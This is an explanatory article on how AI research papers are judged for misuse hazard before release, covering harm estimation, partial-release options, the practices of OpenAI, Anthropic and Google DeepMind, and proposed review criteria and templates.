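# Criteria for judging the hazard of an AI research paper before release

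## What reviewers judge and what they can decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers mostly publish what they find, often with code, data and a trained model. This openness lets other scientists check a result and build on it, but it also makes the result available to everyone else. For example, software that imitates a human voice is useful for translation and audio editing, but *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a case in which criminals used it to pose as a chief executive on the telephone.

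Some AI companies, conferences and journals review certain papers before release to judge whether publishing them would help someone cause harm. Biosecurity and cybersecurity have had procedures for this much longer. In AI, a wide debate began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 over worries that they could be used to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, reported that the field still had no consensus on which research counts as risky.

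### Hazards, misusers and the baseline

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false claims, such as a wrong claim about a drug's safety, which can also hurt people but which ordinary peer review is meant to correct. It is still very broad, and Bostrom's examples range from the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen to spoilers. It also doesn't consider how the harms compare with the benefits of the information, so the label alone is not a reason for a reviewer to hold a paper back.

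Dual-use research is research with a legitimate purpose whose results could also do harm. Read loosely, that covers a great deal of AI. US biosecurity policy works with a narrower class, "dual use research of concern". ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a guide from the preparedness arm of the US health department, gives the 2012 definition: life sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield something open to direct misapplication, with a significant threat and broad consequences. Each qualifier shuts something out, whether a harm nobody could have foreseen, a harm that needs a long chain of further inventions, or a harm that stays small. (Federal agencies have to revise or replace the most recent policy, from 2024, under an executive order of May 2025.)

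A misuser is a person, group or state that would use a published result to cause harm. A defender is anyone who could use the same result to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a software vendor writing a patch or a platform looking for fake accounts.

The baseline is what a misuser could already do without the paper, using the public literature, search engines and whatever AI models are available. A paper's marginal uplift is how much it raises the misuser's chance of success above that baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI, a suitable baseline for measuring what AI adds to cybercrime. A reviewer who borrowed it would wrongly blame a new paper for help that attackers already get from a chatbot. The Partnership on AI notes that every paper that improves the accuracy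 of facial recognition shares the risk of abusive surveillance, and it advises authors to concentrate on what their own contribution adds and cite earlier work for the rest.

### The parts of a paper

"Paper" is shorthand for a bundle. The Partnership on AI counts preprints, blog posts and open-source code as publication, and Shevlane and Dafoe list basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools as things researchers can release separately. An imaginary paper on voice imitation would break up like this:

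| Part | In the voice paper | What a reader still needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A short recording is enough to copy a voice | A method, code, data and computing power |
| Method | The design of the model and the way to train it | Code, data and computing power |
| Code | The programs that do the training | Data and computing power |
| Data | The training recordings | A method, code and computing power |
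| Trained weights | The numbers that training produces and that fix the model's behavior | A suitable computer and some programming skill |
| Easy-to-use tool | A website that turns typed text into the copied voice | Nothing |

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, add ideas for harmful uses, an item that is easy to overlook. Many papers discuss how someone might abuse the work, which can give readers suggestions for doing so. The Partnership on AI's answer is to require this discussion for the review and, where necessary, redact it before publication.

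Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a publication without code or tools will often prompt further work that makes the result easier to apply. Holding back the code therefore delays easier use of the result, and the length of the delay depends on how hard the code is to write.

### The choices

In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, proposed a framework for overseeing research with dual-use potential. Its communication tools, in NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, treat the decision as a matter of content, timing and distribution, and not necessarily as a yes or a no. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the same headings for machine learning. Between them the two documents give reviewers roughly these options:

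- Publish in full, immediately and to everyone. The NSABB suggests that authors may still want to add context, such as the safety measures they took and the public health value of the work.
- Redact, which means publishing without the details that would help a misuser most.
- Delay until a set date or a set event. The event might be the arrival of a fix, or another group's publication of the same technique. A developer can also release weaker versions first and stronger ones later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
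- Restrict access, so that only people who have applied and passed a check receive the sensitive parts.
- Withhold the work altogether.

Redaction, delay and restricted access are forms of partial release, and reviewers can combine them. Microsoft did so with a study that found AI protein design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins to evade the screening software of DNA synthesis companies. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts that the team worked in confidence with those companies and others on better screening, and waited until the fixes were in wide use before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The finding is public, but the data and code are divided into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want them must give their identity, affiliation and intended use to an outside nonprofit, whose expert committee decides whether to grant access. The arrangement also allows material to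 be declassified once the risk subsides.

Trained models allow more degrees of release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, a hosted service, a programming interface, downloadable files and fully open. With a hosted model, outsiders can try the system while the developer keeps the weights and can cut off a user, but the developer loses that control once other people have the weights on their own computers.

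Computer security offers an example of a more limited partial release, in which the public learns the finding but little else. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported the next day, in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, that neither company will publish its methods. Disclosing the finding alone still carries some risk because, as Bostrom notes, showing that something is possible can encourage others to try to repeat it. The companies evidently judged that users' need for the warning outweighed this risk. Their statement urges faster adoption of newer encryption standards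 that the weaknesses do not affect.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four increasingly restrictive levels of release for safety research: public, public with redactions, controlled access, and delayed release. Even at the most restrictive level, researchers announce that the work exists and why they are withholding it, and every restriction needs a date or condition for review. The NSABB's list, by contrast, includes not publishing at all, although the board wanted any restriction to be "the rare exception rather than the rule" and doubted that limited distribution was practical for most scientific journals.

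Every partial option has some scientific drawback. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) announces a plan to open-source its test environment but withholds the worm's code, configurations and experimental data. That seems a sensible division, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning the original experiment.

### A comparison, and a formula for it

With this many options, "Is the paper dangerous?" is a poor question. A paper may be dangerous with its code and harmless without it. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing the available disclosure strategies against one another, and a reviewer can do this by asking, for each option, how much harm it would add compared with withholding the work. In its simplest form the estimate is:

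Expected extra harm = N × Δp × H × T − D

- N is the number of actors who are both capable of using the result and willing to do harm with it.
- Δp is the marginal uplift, expressed as the rise in each actor's chance of success in a year.
- H is the harm from one success.
- T is the lead time in years, from the paper's release to the moment its content would have become known anyway.
- D is the harm that defenders avert because they have the paper.

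The reviewer then weighs the result against the paper's other benefits, such as scientific progress, economic growth and better public oversight of research. The reviewer leaves these benefits out of the subtraction because they can rarely be measured in the same units as the harm.

In an invented example that later sections vary one factor at a time, 20 groups could use a paper's result and would. The paper raises each group's yearly chance of a successful attack by 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. Each successful attack causes 5,000 casualties, and someone else would have published the same result two years later. Twenty groups times 0.001 is 0.02 extra successful attacks a year, or 0.04 over the two years. Multiplied by 5,000, that is 200 expected casualties, before subtracting any benefit to defenders.

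The figure of 200 casualties is an average. On these figures, there is about a 96 percent chance that the paper leads to no extra attack and about a 4 percent chance that it leads to one with 5,000 casualties. Publication would reduce harm on balance if defenders could use the paper to avert more than 200 expected casualties.

Each release choice changes different terms of the formula. Redaction mainly lowers Δp, and it also lowers N if some groups can't do the work without the missing details. Delay shortens T and may give defenders time to prepare. Restricted access is meant to cut N while keeping most of D, which is why it appeals to people on both sides of the openness debate. Withholding reduces the first four factors to zero but also gives up D and the other benefits.

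Murray and colleagues use the same structure in current risk modeling, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The formula here combines attempts and success into a single yearly chance and adds lead time, because a paper's effect ends once the knowledge is available elsewhere. In the Murray study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one type of attack and disagreed much more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions at this stage, but defends publishing them because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Finding those disagreements is probably the best use of the formula in a review as well.

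It also treats all 20 groups as alike, which they never are. Groups too weak to apply a result gain nothing from it, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that groups able to discover it themselves gain little. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which uses a similar multiplication to estimate harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, also accounts for AI drawing less skilled newcomers into the most demanding kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail. Assuming newcomers succeed as often as veterans would overstate the harm. When groups differ a lot, it is safer to calculate the harm separately for each kind of group and add the results.

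In practice researchers usually reason through the factors in words. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how fragile the sources behind AI search answers are, gives three reasons for publishing. Firms already sell this kind of manipulation, so the uplift is small. Defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, so D is large. Without the evidence, nobody could judge how serious the problem is, so publishing also has a benefit of the other kind. The researchers still hold back their content templates and other working tools. Their argument is reasonable, but they have an interest in publishing, and an outside reviewer would want to test the claim that defenders gain more.

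### Harms outside the formula

The formula covers only deliberate misuse, but published research can also lead to accidents. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a biology laboratory with poor safety standards that uses published work and lets a disease escape. They suggest that much of the reasoning about attackers also applies to careless users, but the remedy may differ, because researchers can sometimes fix a fault in the technology before release.

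Surveillance and discrimination fit the formula even less well, since the people responsible may be acting legally and may see no harm in what they do. The Partnership on AI cites research that claimed to infer sexual orientation or "trustworthiness" from photographs of faces. Such a case involves no attack that could succeed or fail, and H has no obvious value. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a harm that can occur without anyone using the technology. Once people know that convincing fake video exists, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Acceleration, the harm expected from speeding up general AI capabilities, also lies outside the formula and needs separate treatment.

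Most AI papers raise none of these concerns strongly. A new variant of a standard training procedure, for example, is so far from any particular application that its consequences, good and bad, are nearly impossible to list. *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated checks of whether research can be reproduced, answers "N/A" to the question about misuse safeguards on a standard conference checklist, meaning that the work poses no such risk. Under the accompanying guidelines, many papers need no safeguards. For the same reason, the NSABB's procedure ends the dual-use analysis early if a reviewer identifies no risk in communicating the work.

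## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they weigh

The companies that build the most capable models decide for themselves which of their results to publish. Outsiders know their criteria from charters, release announcements, staff remarks and leaks to newspapers. OpenAI gave the most detailed account in 2019, about a text generator that its chief executive no longer thinks was worth worrying about. Most later statements are a sentence or two long, and several mention both safety and competition.

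### OpenAI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research as a public good, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. A reviewer could not apply this forecast to a paper, because OpenAI did not specify any type of result, size of harm or length of delay.

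Two other passages of the Charter bear indirectly on publication. OpenAI feared a race late in the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also believed it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI to have much effect on how the technology turned out. Anyone who accepts both points has a safety reason to keep methods from rivals, though doing so would also suit investors.

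OpenAI acted on the forecast in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 and quoted the Charter's sentence in its explanation. It published a paper and the smallest version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It worried about fake news, fake reviews, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI conceded that other groups could reproduce the work, but argued that holding back would limit who did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

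The company was more explicit in May 2019, when it released the next size up. It listed some of the considerations behind that step, and most of them correspond to terms in the formula for expected extra harm:

| What OpenAI considered | Term it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| How easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model | N and Δp |
| How much human work the text still needed | Δp |
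| How likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and when | T |
| Evidence of use in the wild, and expert guesses about uses nobody can observe | N and Δp |
| Proofs of concept, such as a generator of fake reviews | Δp |
| Demand for the model for beneficial purposes | Benefits outside the formula, perhaps D |
| Advice from experts and other interested parties | Any of them |

OpenAI attached no weights to these entries, and none of them is H, the harm from one successful misuse. A reviewer at another company could still have used the list by going through it line by line in a meeting.

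By November 2019, when OpenAI released the full model, it had measurements for some of the entries. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of generated text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version, which was already public. OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason for the release, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

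Comparing the new model with the previous release was right for that decision, since nobody could recall the weights already in circulation. But a developer that always makes this comparison can go from a harmless model to a harmful one in steps that each look small. The version released in May had scored 6.07 for credibility, so the last two steps together raised the score by 0.84 points, more than four times the 0.19 of the final step.

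OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. In its technical report of March 2023, it omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say which reason applied to which omission. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more salient reason for the moment, and that he expected safety to matter more as models became more potent. OpenAI also planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

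In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles, which heise online contrasts with the Charter in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Altman sets out five in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes the Charter's sentence on publishing. Altman neither withdraws nor replaces that sentence, although he promises openness about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change.

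Altman calls the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" that nonetheless led the company to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successively stronger systems and learning from how people use them. This is a little harsh on OpenAI in 2019. The harm was smaller than the company feared, but it had said at the time that it was unsure, and the nine-month delay did little damage. In the same document, Altman recommends "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, which fairly describes how OpenAI handled GPT-2.

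### Anthropic

Anthropic's main stated concern is speeding up AI progress. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it wrote that for this reason it generally does not publish capabilities research, which makes AI better at tasks in general. The essay's other two categories of technical research were developing training methods that make systems safer, and testing and studying such methods.

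The essay also treats the best publicly available systems as something like a baseline. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and those systems had narrowed. By this reasoning, a release speeds up the field less when comparable abilities are already visible elsewhere.

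Sorting papers by subject does not cleanly separate safety research from work that advances AI capabilities, though. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly out of safety research and also helped turn language models into products that sell. Stanford researchers credited even interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, with progress that made their work on Hyena possible. Hyena is an architecture meant to handle long texts with much less computation than the standard one.

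A member of Anthropic's staff said in 2023 that the company regards no area of research as "blanket safe to publish". It considers each release separately and weighs the expected safety benefit against the risk of advancing capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal infohazard (information hazard) review. The staff member would not detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish, because doing so would itself be irresponsible.

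That excuse applies to only part of what Anthropic keeps private. Publishing a list of results it thinks dangerous would certainly point people toward them, but publishing the questions its reviewers ask would reveal very little, and biosecurity bodies have published their own for years. Outsiders know which factors Anthropic weighs, but not how much acceleration it will accept for a given gain in safety or whether its review treats help to criminals separately.

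Conjecture, a much smaller AI safety company in London, published its internal policy in July 2022, also with the aim of not speeding up AI capabilities. The policy sorts information into three levels. Only particular individuals may know secret information, employees and perhaps a few selected outsiders may know private information, and anyone may know public information. Each secret or private project has a document that records who knows about it. The policy is far more concrete than anything in *Core Views*, but it mostly covers how to keep information secret, so two careful employees could follow it exactly and still disagree about which level a new training method belongs in.

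### Google DeepMind

The best-known account of how Google DeepMind decides what to publish comes from seven current and former research scientists who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which relays the newspaper's report, they described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and authors often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that showed its Gemini model in a poor light.

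The newspaper also reported, citing one employee, that DeepMind had blocked two papers. The first found Gemini less capable or less safe than its rivals. The second revealed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and DeepMind reportedly stopped it because it feared publication would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities and said it routinely publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy, which requires researchers to give the affected company a chance to fix a flaw before they make it public.

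Responsible disclosure is a proper hazard criterion because it ties the delay to the arrival of a countermeasure and applies equally to friends and rivals. The six-month embargo looks more like a commercial rule, since six months is a long time in the market for AI models and the delay protects a product lead. A hazard might also fade in that time if someone finds a fix or another group publishes the same method, but there is no reason for that to happen on the same schedule for every strategic paper. The reported reluctance to embarrass Gemini has no hazard rationale, because readers choosing between models would be safer if they knew which one was less safe.

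Withholding research has drawbacks too. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for science, doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold as readily under the new rules. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has helped biologists a great deal, but it may be a poor example because the embargo as reported covers generative AI.

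A better example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. One current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. Google's shareholders might well wish it had kept the design to itself, given what OpenAI built with it, and people who think AI has advanced too fast might wish the same.

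### Telling a hazard from a trade secret

This overlap is the main objection to all three companies' accounts. An outsider can often make a reasonable guess at a company's motive for holding back a paper over misuse, because the details a criminal would want are seldom the ones a competitor would pay for. Guessing the motive is almost impossible when the worry is acceleration, because a company that cared only about slowing the race and one that cared only about market share would both hold back the results that most help other developers catch up.

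A company's motive for withholding research matters even if the dangerous papers stay private, because commercial and safety motives lead to different behavior in other cases. A company with a commercial motive may keep a paper private after the hazard has passed, or publish a dangerous result because it makes good advertising. It also has a reason to hide findings that outsiders need to judge its products.

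A dispute in the fall of 2026 over outside evaluators, the organizations that test AI companies' models and assess their safety, made the problem public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside them would carry trade secrets to rivals. Another source, who knew of earlier dealings with the labs, said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

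The companies described their terms as milder. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may say when the cuts were large. In these replies, neither company distinguished details kept confidential because they are dangerous from those kept confidential because they are valuable.

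Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to safety "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". It gave compute and training information as examples. Anthropic's remedy is to let evaluators see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. It said it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like an employee's.

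METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, show how much a company can still withhold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to redact any passage or veto the whole review, but it redacted nothing.

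The terms behind METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, were more favorable to the evaluator. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from a companion piece released the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

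The likely explanation is that the two teams had different access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal Risk Report, while the November team had seen extensive internal data and so could have revealed far more. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's secrecy, because it also rises when the company lets evaluators see more.

Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They may have followed the policy set out three years earlier in *Core Views*, or equally they may have protected trade secrets. Probably they did both. The two aims overlap almost completely here because METR was assessing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and evidence on that question is likely to include details that a rival could copy.

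METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because of the redactions, readers who want to judge that disagreement for themselves cannot see much of the related evidence. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without giving away their content.

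A developer can also leave information out of a report without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use the models. Anthropic summarized the results, and METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate.

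An evaluator with this kind of access could reduce the ambiguity by recording whether the reason for each redaction was misuse, acceleration or business. Many redactions would have two reasons, but readers would at least learn how much of the missing material was removed without a safety reason, which outsiders can't currently work out.

A company's motive for secrecy is easier to judge when secrecy brings it little commercial advantage. OpenAI had no commercial product to protect when it held back GPT-2 in February 2019, although some critics accused it of courting publicity. The weaknesses in internet cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 are a stronger example, because neither company sells ways of breaking encryption. In the joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026), the two companies make three points relevant to a hazard review: the findings pose no immediate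 threat to the public, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Anthropic has published other papers on cryptography, so the subject alone evidently does not determine whether it publishes.

Even here the companies have some commercial interest in secrecy, since the methods might reveal something about the unreleased models that found the weaknesses. Constantin reports that both companies will move their own systems to the newer, unaffected encryption standards by the middle of 2027, but other users will take longer. The hazard should shrink as those users finish moving, so a decision to publish the methods then would be good evidence that the hazard was the real reason for secrecy.

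## Written criteria proposed for AI papers

The AI companies have published little about how they judge a paper, but nonprofits and academics have written out criteria that any reviewer could use. The Partnership on AI's white paper of May 2021 lists features that might make research riskier but does not assign them scores. Five of its six recommendations are meant to get researchers, their managers and peer reviewers to think and talk about consequences, and only the sixth is about judging whether a paper is too dangerous to publish.

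### Choosing which papers to examine

The Partnership on AI suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the more a paper contributes, the more its authors should reflect on its possible consequences. A short statement may be enough for an incremental advance, but a major breakthrough or a novel application needs more. Authors should also report how much computing power they used, since this indicates how much someone would need to train a similar model for misuse.

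A rule based on the size of a paper's contribution is convenient because reviewers already judge size, but size is an imperfect guide to hazard. The Partnership on AI concedes in a footnote that a small improvement to a technology with well-known harmful uses could push it past a tipping point. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which held two workshops with the Partnership, suggested stricter publication requirements for research that peer reviewers judged riskier. It also thought that benchmarks or outside expert panels could help set an acceptable level of risk. The Montreal rule rightly ties scrutiny to risk, but someone has to estimate that risk before deciding how much scrutiny a paper needs.

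The Partnership on AI proposes dividing review between two groups. Ordinary peer reviewers would judge how well the authors have engaged with possible consequences, much as they judge whether the authors know the earlier literature. A separate group of experts from several disciplines would examine papers that seem to pose a significant risk and look for a way to publish them in some form.

This group should not rely only on the risks that authors admit. If it did, authors who described a serious misuse would fare worse than those who left it out, and people would soon learn to omit such risks.

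The list of risk features comes later, among the white paper's unsolved problems. The Partnership on AI was considering whether AI could have something like the biosafety levels that biology laboratories use, and suggested that research might belong at a higher level if it:

- makes certain activities vastly more scalable
- implicates vulnerable communities or involves protected characteristics, such as race
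- represents a significant advance in a contentious domain
- departs radically from common machine learning designs or represents a paradigm shift
- enables the impersonation of humans or human capabilities
- has applications that could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or degrade institutions

The Partnership on AI calls this list incomplete and adds that such research is not inherently problematic. It does not define the levels or say how many features would put a paper in a higher level. A paper on swapping actors' faces in films might have three or four of the features, while a paper revealing a flaw in one hospital's software might have none.

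All six features describe the research or its applications. None covers what misusers can already do, how soon someone else would publish the result, or whether a countermeasure exists. A conference can therefore use the list to choose papers for review, but the reviewers would need other criteria to decide.

### From a published result to actual harm

Two years earlier, Ovadya and Whittlestone had worked out some of those other criteria. They described how a new capability can lead to sustained misuse, using voice imitation as their main example.

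People who would misuse a capability first have to notice it and believe that it will help them. Groups that already use edited audio for political manipulation are likely to notice it, but a scammer may still have to persuade a superior that the new technique is worth the cost.

They then have to make it work, which depends on several things a reviewer can ask about separately:

- whether they can find people with the necessary skills
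- whether they can reproduce the result from the papers, code and models available
- whether they can modify the system to get around safeguards, such as a requirement for the speaker's consent
- whether the technique fits into what they already do, as a copied voice might fit into an established telephone scam
- whether the surroundings help them, as they did in the US in 2019, when a caller could easily fake a relative's number

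Even then, misusers may drop a technique if they cannot measure its results or if others can easily detect it.

This is more useful to a reviewer than a single guess at Δp, the marginal uplift in the formula for expected extra harm. Two reviewers who disagree about the total may find that they disagree only about whether scammers can hire programmers, which they can look into.

The breakdown also shows why a lack of known misuse is weak evidence of safety. By 2019, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years, but nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, which made harmful use much less likely. A simple app could have changed that quickly, and Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that an increase in access to a technology is generally irreversible.

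One proposal sorts hazards by what the misuser receives. Ready-made software helps people with few skills or little motivation. Data, code and detailed information help people with some technical ability but no good researchers. An idea helps people who had not realized that a technology could serve their purposes.

The remedies can conflict. Keeping quiet about voice fraud may stop some criminals from getting the idea, but telephone companies may not spend money on preventing it until the public is worried.

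Ovadya and Whittlestone say they are not arguing for any specific approach to release, and they set no levels or thresholds for their factors. They say a line would be hard to draw because research often advances in steps too small to show where it becomes dangerous, and because the goal of a whole field may be open to abuse. Convincing computer dialogue, for example, could support people or manipulate them. Their work influenced the Partnership on AI, whose white paper cites it for redaction, staged release and limiting code to vetted people.

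The Partnership on AI's project page has a draft list of questions that is closer to a set of review criteria than the white paper is. Authors using the list would consider who might want to misuse the work and whether those people have the money, skills, data and computing power to do so. They would also estimate how likely another group is to make the same discovery, and how soon. They would then consider what research could limit the harm and whom to tell before release.

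Some questions require authors to imagine what might follow from their decision. In one, they picture a research assistant approaching them with a look of dread two weeks after publication, and work out what has happened. In another, they imagine regretting publication a year later, and then imagine regretting not having published. Imagining the second regret is valuable because reviewers who look only for dangers will usually find some.

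Like the white paper, the draft has no scores and no rules linking answers to forms of release. It does offer options between publishing all the code and withholding all of it, such as releasing code that trains a model on a single graphics chip, which is much less open to misuse than code that makes it easy to use hundreds.

### Ten questions about catastrophe

In 2023 Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, proposed a questionnaire for companies trying to build AGI. They took the idea from safety checklists in aviation and medicine, and from a checklist on long-term AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika. Researchers would fill it in before any major decision to share a finding or a model. Shortened, the questions are:

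1. What harm could come from the work, its release or the attention it gets, and can we reduce it?
2. How might our decision raise or lower the likelihood of a catastrophe from advanced AI? If the release did cause great harm, what might have happened?
3. Does the work speed up AI progress or the race toward powerful systems? If another group released it and we did not have it, would that help us build AGI or push us to move faster?
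4. Could it contribute to unjustified hype or incautious ideas about AI among the public?
5. What would happen if other groups made a norm of releasing this kind of work?
6. How would it affect other AI companies, and how much would it benefit incautious ones?
7. What are the main intended benefits of sharing it?
8. How far could we achieve them with something less than full disclosure, such as staged release or access for selected safety researchers?
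9. Have we considered consulting outsiders, and have we had colleagues attack our publication plan?
10. Is there anything else we should mention or are unsure about?

Finally, the researchers propose what to release, to whom, when, how and why, and describe how they will prevent leaks and monitor the effects.

Questions 3 to 6 are about the AI industry and the public, and reflect the team's fear of a race to AGI. Question 3 includes an especially good test, in which researchers judge how much a result would help a rival by imagining that the rival had it first. The questionnaire has no question about how soon others would find the result, because the team handles that through a separate scheme for timing releases.

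It also contains one number, a threshold for the size of a harm with no probability attached. Wasil and colleagues suggest defining a catastrophe as an AI incident with 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in economic losses. If the researchers can think of a story of great harm that is "at least somewhat plausible", they should consider alternative ways to release the work.

In the earlier invented example of 20 groups, the paper carried about a 4 percent chance of an attack with 5,000 casualties. If a fifth of them died, the attack would meet the definition, and most people would find the scenario plausible enough. But a paper with a one in 10,000 chance of such an attack could also qualify if its authors described the scenario convincingly. The questionnaire would prompt a discussion of alternatives in both cases, but it wouldn't show that the first paper deserved much more caution.

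### Justifying a restriction

Wasil and colleagues want researchers to think hard before they release something. Navaie's template of July 2026 puts the burden on those who want to hold something back. It belongs to a code for research on AI safety and alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' goals and behavior compatible with human values. A committee has to complete and sign five parts for every restriction, and a missing part is a reason to refuse it. Although Navaie wrote the template for safety research, it would also suit the imaginary voice paper:

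| Part | What the committee records | Invented entry for the voice paper |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale | Telephone scammers who pose as relatives, across a whole country |
| Plausibility and magnitude | How plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect | Very plausible, with moderate losses for each victim |
| Mitigation feasibility | Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access is practical | Leaving out the trained weights would stop most scammers |
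| Disclosure level | The level of release that applies | Public with redactions |
| Re-evaluation | A date or condition for considering wider release | When telephone companies can detect copied voices |

The fourth part refers to Navaie's "disclosure ladder", which has four levels of release, L0 to L3. At L0, researchers publish the code, the evaluation method, overall results and whatever data the law allows. At L1, they publish but remove prompts, weights or attack details that could give someone a dangerous capability, and record the reason. At L2, they give the sensitive material to vetted outsiders who try to replicate the result or break it. At L3, they withhold the material until the risk has fallen or a countermeasure exists.

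Navaie wants to let others check a claim without giving everyone the means to repeat something dangerous. Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but not the recipe for making the drug.

The order of the levels is a little odd, since a three-month delay at L3 may restrict readers less than permanent vetting at L2. Reviewers would probably do better to choose the audience and the length of any delay separately.

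A bigger gap is that no rule connects the severity of a harm to a level. Two committees could agree that a misuse was severe but unlikely and still choose different levels, one L1 and the other L2. Navaie sorts research into four tiers, from exploratory ideas to claims that justify deploying a system, but these tiers determine how much evidence a safety claim needs, not how dangerous the research would be to publish.

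The ladder is also supposed to protect trade secrets, but the template has no place to give a commercial reason. A committee that applied the template strictly would require a company to name a plausible misuser or give up the restriction. This unintended effect might be useful, because it is hard to tell hazards from trade secrets in AI companies' own redactions.

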